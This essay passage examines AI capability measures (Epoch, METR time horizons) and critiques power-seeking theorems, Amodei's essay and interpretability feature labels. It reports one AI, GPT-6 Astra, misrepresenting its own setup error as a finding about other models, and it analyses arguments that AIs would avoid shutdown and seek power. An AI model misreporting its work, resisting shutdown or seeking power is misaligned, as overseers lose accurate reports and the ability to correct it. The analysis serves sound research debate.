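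Epoch's comparisons between models need some caution because there are few tasks, and all of them come from one research organisation. With 11 tasks, a model that met every requirement on two where its rival met none, and tied on the rest, would lead by 18 points.

The hand-graded score is an abstraction too. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the graded tasks if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do about two-thirds of Epoch's work. The models may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A single error of this kind can make a whole report worthless, which a percentage of requirements met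 doesn't show. The average can also understate progress. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, so this success no longer counts towards the score.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, expresses a model's ability in human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon, at which p is one half, and b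 sets how steeply success declines.

If a model has a two-hour horizon and b is 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. If b is 2, it predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks but only 6% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is the same in both cases, so a user who needs reliable results should also look at the 80% horizon, which METR publishes.

How long a task takes people does not fully determine whether a model will succeed at it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task.

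METR also warns that the horizon is not the length of time a model can work on its own. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude. The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and knowledge built up over time. METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR does not conclude from an eight-hour horizon that AI can do a day of anybody's job. Someone who draws that conclusion commits the fallacy, because it depends on aspects of work that the measure leaves out.

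In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Results were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

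Equal multiples of the time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

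The trend is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the individual horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 is a little under five months of progress. A forecaster can tolerate an error of that size if the trend also holds for the work being forecast.

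*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI to check estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Other people had extrapolated these estimates from Epoch's index and METR's results. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. METR did not measure these lengths itself, so some of the discrepancy may come from converting one index into another.

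If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag behind the estimates by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, and the trend would still be useful for forecasting. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and the trend will become less useful for predicting when AI can do the work.

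## Formal models treated as descriptions of AI systems

The scores in the previous section summarise what AI systems have already done. Nobody can yet test systems far more capable than people, so arguments about them often rest on formal models of ideal agents. Critics say people who use these models forget how little the models resemble the systems that developers train. Some critics make a similar complaint about statistical descriptions of what happens inside today's language models.

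### Optimisation measured in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a way to measure how strongly an agent shapes the world without describing how it thinks. He set it out in two 2008 posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. If p is the share of all possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it reached, its optimisation power is −log₂ p bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. Producing a working car takes vastly more, since almost no other arrangement of the same atoms would be a vehicle.

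If an agent reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes, p is 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits. If someone describes the same situation with 64 outcomes, each covering 16 of the original ones, the score is 6 bits. This coarser description no longer separates the best outcome from the 15 grouped with it. But the score can change even when the description loses nothing the agent cares about. For a traveller who wants only to get home, arriving scores 1 bit if the possible outcomes are "home" and "not home", and 10 bits if "not home" is split into 1,023 different places.

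Yudkowsky himself says that the score is "relative to a measure and a preference ordering". A measure is a rule for how much weight each outcome gets, and counting every outcome equally is one such rule. A later post, *How to measure optimisation power*, asks what "a million random tries" means in the definition, which amounts to asking which rule to use. Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems. He offered it as an ideal for practical measures to approximate, so he did not mistake it for a measurement taken from a machine.

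Whatever the weights, if two agents have the same preferences and face the same problem, the one that gets the better result never scores lower. The weights do affect the size of the gap, and they matter a great deal when comparing scores on different problems. An agent that finds the best of a billion outcomes scores about 30 bits and one that finds the best of a thousand scores about 10, even if the billion were easy to search. One commenter therefore complained that the score mostly reflects the size of the problem. The score also ignores effort, so a program that tries every possibility in turn gets the highest possible score. Yudkowsky responded by defining intelligence as efficient optimisation and dividing the score by the resources used.

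His case that AI could be dangerous requires only that a system can reliably steer events towards outcomes it ranks highly, and that some possible systems rank outcomes very differently from people, so it doesn't depend on the number. Counting becomes important when someone adds that outcomes good for people are unlikely because they are a tiny share of all possible outcomes. That follows if something like chance selects the outcome, but developers don't select by chance, even if their control is imperfect.

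### What most reward functions favour

The power-seeking theorems also count possibilities, in this case possible goals. They show that, under stated assumptions, most goals favour keeping options open or gaining resources. The best known is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, and ask which moves would earn the most reward in the long run.

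Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to a single final state, or carry on, which lets it choose any of three final states. It stays in its final state for good, and only the reward there matters. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Carrying on is therefore optimal for three quarters of reward functions. If carrying on let the agent choose among 99 final states, the share would be 99%.

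The theorem does not depend on any particular distribution. Four different rewards, say 9, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of these, and one of the other three states gets it in the remaining 18. "Most" in the theorem refers to reshufflings of this kind. Whatever the rewards, at least as many reshufflings favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues point out that models of an agent's task often represent being switched off as one state that the agent can never leave, and infer that optimal agents would tend to avoid it. They conjecture, without proof, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

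The disputed step is the inference from "most reward functions" to "most trained systems". Developers choose reward functions for a purpose and do not reshuffle them. If 95% of the reward functions they chose favoured shutdown, only 5% of their optimal agents would prefer to carry on, although three quarters of all reward functions would still favour carrying on. The theorem also concerns agents that are optimal for their reward. Turner and colleagues assume in a footnote that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. They say this is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and false in others.

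### Thorstad's criticism

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but the theorems come closest to supporting the first.

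Thorstad also applies the counting argument to a person who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we reshuffle the moral values of these four acts, helping comes out best only a quarter of the time. This gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her. We would expect an AI system to harm her only if we assumed that its grasp of morality or its motivation to act morally was badly deficient, and Thorstad says that this assumption needs a separate argument.

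His most original objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each of them it does something like counting sheep. Adding Dreamland to the small example reverses the result:

| Harmless final states | Final states if the agent carries on | Share of reward functions that favour carrying on |
|---|---|---|
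| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 9 | 3 | 25% |

Defenders of the theorem could accept the last row, but then developers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see nine ways of counting sheep as much the same thing. That answer is more sensible, but it depends on what the agent values, so it no longer relies on counting states. The traveller example has a similar problem, because the traveller's score rose when someone listed more places that were not home.

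A defender can still say that the states an active agent could reach differ in ways that matter to many goals, whereas the states in Dreamland do not. For example, a system whose goal is to build things can build nothing in Dreamland. This is reasonable and may well be true of many goals that training could produce, but it is a claim about those goals that the theorem does not establish.

Thorstad makes similar objections to an older result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015). Their agent divides the universe into regions and gives each a weight according to how much it cares about what happens there. If it could lose at most 5 units of value in one region, and that region's resources would bring more than 5 units elsewhere, it takes them. Humanity does badly if our region has a low weight. The model includes no reason why developers would give our region a low weight, and with a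 high enough weight the agent would instead move resources towards us.

Turner has moved away from the assumption of optimality. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli note that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They extend the result to a range of decision-makers whose behaviour someone can redirect by changing a setting, such as the reward. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for AI safety work, and thinks the later paper has a chance of applying to realistic agents. This answers part of the criticism, but "most settings" of the reward still means most possible settings, whereas developers try a few and keep those that seem to work.

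Developers have limited control over a system's goals because they judge the system by its behaviour in training and testing, and different goals can produce the same behaviour there. If many goals fit the tests, the share of those goals that are dangerous matters again. But turning that share into a probability requires knowing which goals training tends to favour.

### Amodei and the reply to him

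In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticises a less mathematical version of the argument, in which an AI system trained on many different tasks would learn that power helps with all of them and would then seek power in the real world. He says that pessimists treat "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as if it were definitive proof. This is close to Whitehead's charge, though neither Amodei nor Thorstad uses the term "misplaced concreteness" or calls the mistake reification.

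Amodei thinks the argument hides many assumptions, and one of the most important is that an AI system single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text, and later training selects among these more than it installs a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model does not have to work out how to do it from the goal alone.

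Amodei nevertheless accepts a weaker argument for danger. He argues that training produces many strange behaviours, that some of them will be persistent and coherent, and that some of those will be destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. This argument does not depend on any theorem, so Thorstad's objections would not refute it even if they were all correct. Amodei's company sells these models, which gives him a reason to prefer the view that careful developers can manage the risk.

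A LessWrong commenter answers in *on the adolescence of technology* that the single-minded pursuit of one goal is a conclusion people have argued for, not a hidden assumption. Even an agent that values several things may devote nearly all its resources to one of them. Suppose its utility function is U = −1/(3x³) − 1/y, where x and y are the resources it spends on two goods. Both goods have diminishing returns, but those on x diminish faster. The agent does best when another unit spent on either good would add the same utility, which happens when y = x². With 110 units to spend, it puts 100 into y, or 91%. With 10,100 units, it puts 10,000 into y, or 99%.

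The calculation shows that having several goals doesn't guarantee that a very powerful agent will behave in a balanced way. But it assumes that the agent has a fixed utility function and uses everything it can obtain to maximise that function. Amodei doubts that trained models are agents of this kind, so the example does not address his objection.

Another reply, posted in a forum discussion of his essay, is that seeking power has real advantages, which are well documented in markets, biology, games and computer security. The writer argues that present AI systems are not very powerful, so the absence of these dynamics in them does not refute the argument. The writer also says that if someone builds a capable system that doesn't seek power, someone else can build a stronger one that does.

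Weak systems are poor evidence about strong ones, but the examples support a narrower conclusion than the writer draws. In a market, firms that fail to grow often lose out to firms that do, so competition explains why the survivors seek growth. A developer who trains one model can reward it for staying within limits, and there may be no rival to displace it. Another participant in the discussion imagined a programming system that understands how taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing some software, but just writes the software because training has shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code exists. The possibility of a stronger rival is a serious concern, but mainly about what other developers will do.

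The reply would also be hard to test if it applied only to systems that nobody has built. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They say that a theory with predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". They have a stake in the matter too, since they wrote on the blog of their own AI company, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further. Arepo, who claims no expertise in the field, suspects that the idea of power as a useful means to most ends is too murky for anyone to have drawn real predictions from it.

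If capable agents tend to seek power, power-seeking should become more common as systems become more capable and pursue longer plans, unless developers train against it.

### Features inside language models

Interpretability researchers study how AI systems work internally. They extract features, which are patterns in a model's internal numbers, and label them with concepts. In *Reify This* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht argue that this is reification, the same mistake Gould found in the psychologists who extracted g.

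The essay's main example is an experiment at Anthropic. A language model converts text into lists of numbers and transforms them step by step. The researchers recorded these numbers inside Claude and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find recurring patterns in them. In outline, the autoencoder approximates each list x as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the weights are zero for any one piece of text. The essay describes this as a modern form of factor analysis that produces a dictionary of millions of factors instead of a single g.

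According to the essay, one feature became active whenever Claude processed pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge or its name in English, Chinese, or Tagalog. When the researchers held the corresponding internal numbers fixed and asked Claude what it was, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht object to treating such patterns as the model's concepts and to how the patterns got their labels. The researchers sent the texts that most strongly activated each feature back to Claude and asked it to write a label. The essay calls the bridge a cherry-picked example and says that for every clean feature there are hundreds or thousands of senseless text sequences, but it cites no count. Its three examples of bad labels come from other researchers' experiments. Two are plainly wrong: one network labelled the word "In" as a space followed by a capital T or D, and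 another label described a sentence about Homer as "numeric values and related words". The third, "the word 'way'" for the word "way", is dull but correct.

Neither three examples from other experiments nor the single bridge example can show how many of Anthropic's millions of labels are accurate. A random sample would be better evidence for either side. If people checked 100 features chosen at random and found 80 accurate labels, the true share would probably lie between about 72% and 88%. They could check each label by using it to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

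Interpretability researchers can also change a feature and see whether the model's output changes. If it does, the feature is more than a summary of correlations. The psychologists had only correlations, because no one could raise a person's g and see whether every test score went up.

An effect alone is weak support for the label, since a large enough change to almost any of a model's internal numbers will alter its output. The bridge experiment is more convincing because the output changed as expected if the label were correct. Researchers can strengthen this evidence by making an equally large change in a random direction and checking that the model does not start talking about bridges. Even then, the label might be slightly wrong. A feature for famous landmarks in San Francisco could produce similar answers, and only a question on which the two features would produce different answers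 could distinguish them. Forcing a pattern to an artificial value also does not show what it does in ordinary use.

How much these gaps matter depends on the inference, as in the three-part test. Someone who wants to make a chatbot talk about a bridge needs a feature only to produce that effect, but someone who wants to use a feature labelled "deception" to certify that a model is honest needs much more. Suppose the feature is active in 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, and that 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive. It will flag 90 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, and miss ten deceptive answers. That could be useful for choosing answers to examine more closely, but a company that took the feature to be deception itself would be wrong in about eleven of every twelve accusations it made against the model.

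The step from features to feelings is larger. An essay in The Ideas Letter accuses the field of mistaking a probability distribution for a reasoning soul. It quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that researchers had found "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". Olah had added that he did not know what the findings meant, so he did not commit the fallacy. A listener would commit it by concluding from his words that Claude feels grief.

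Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht extend the charge to chatbots, which they call machines for automated reification. They discuss Allan Brooks, a father in Toronto who came to believe during three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had invented a new field of mathematics. They ask how his case differs from the standard method in interpretability, since in both a language model supplies a plausible name for a pattern. Interpretability differs in that researchers can test a label with an experiment that might fail. They also say that normal science cannot correct this kind of reification, yet they quote the mathematician Terence Tao identifying the error in ChatGPT's response to Brooks, which blurred technical terms with their informal meanings.
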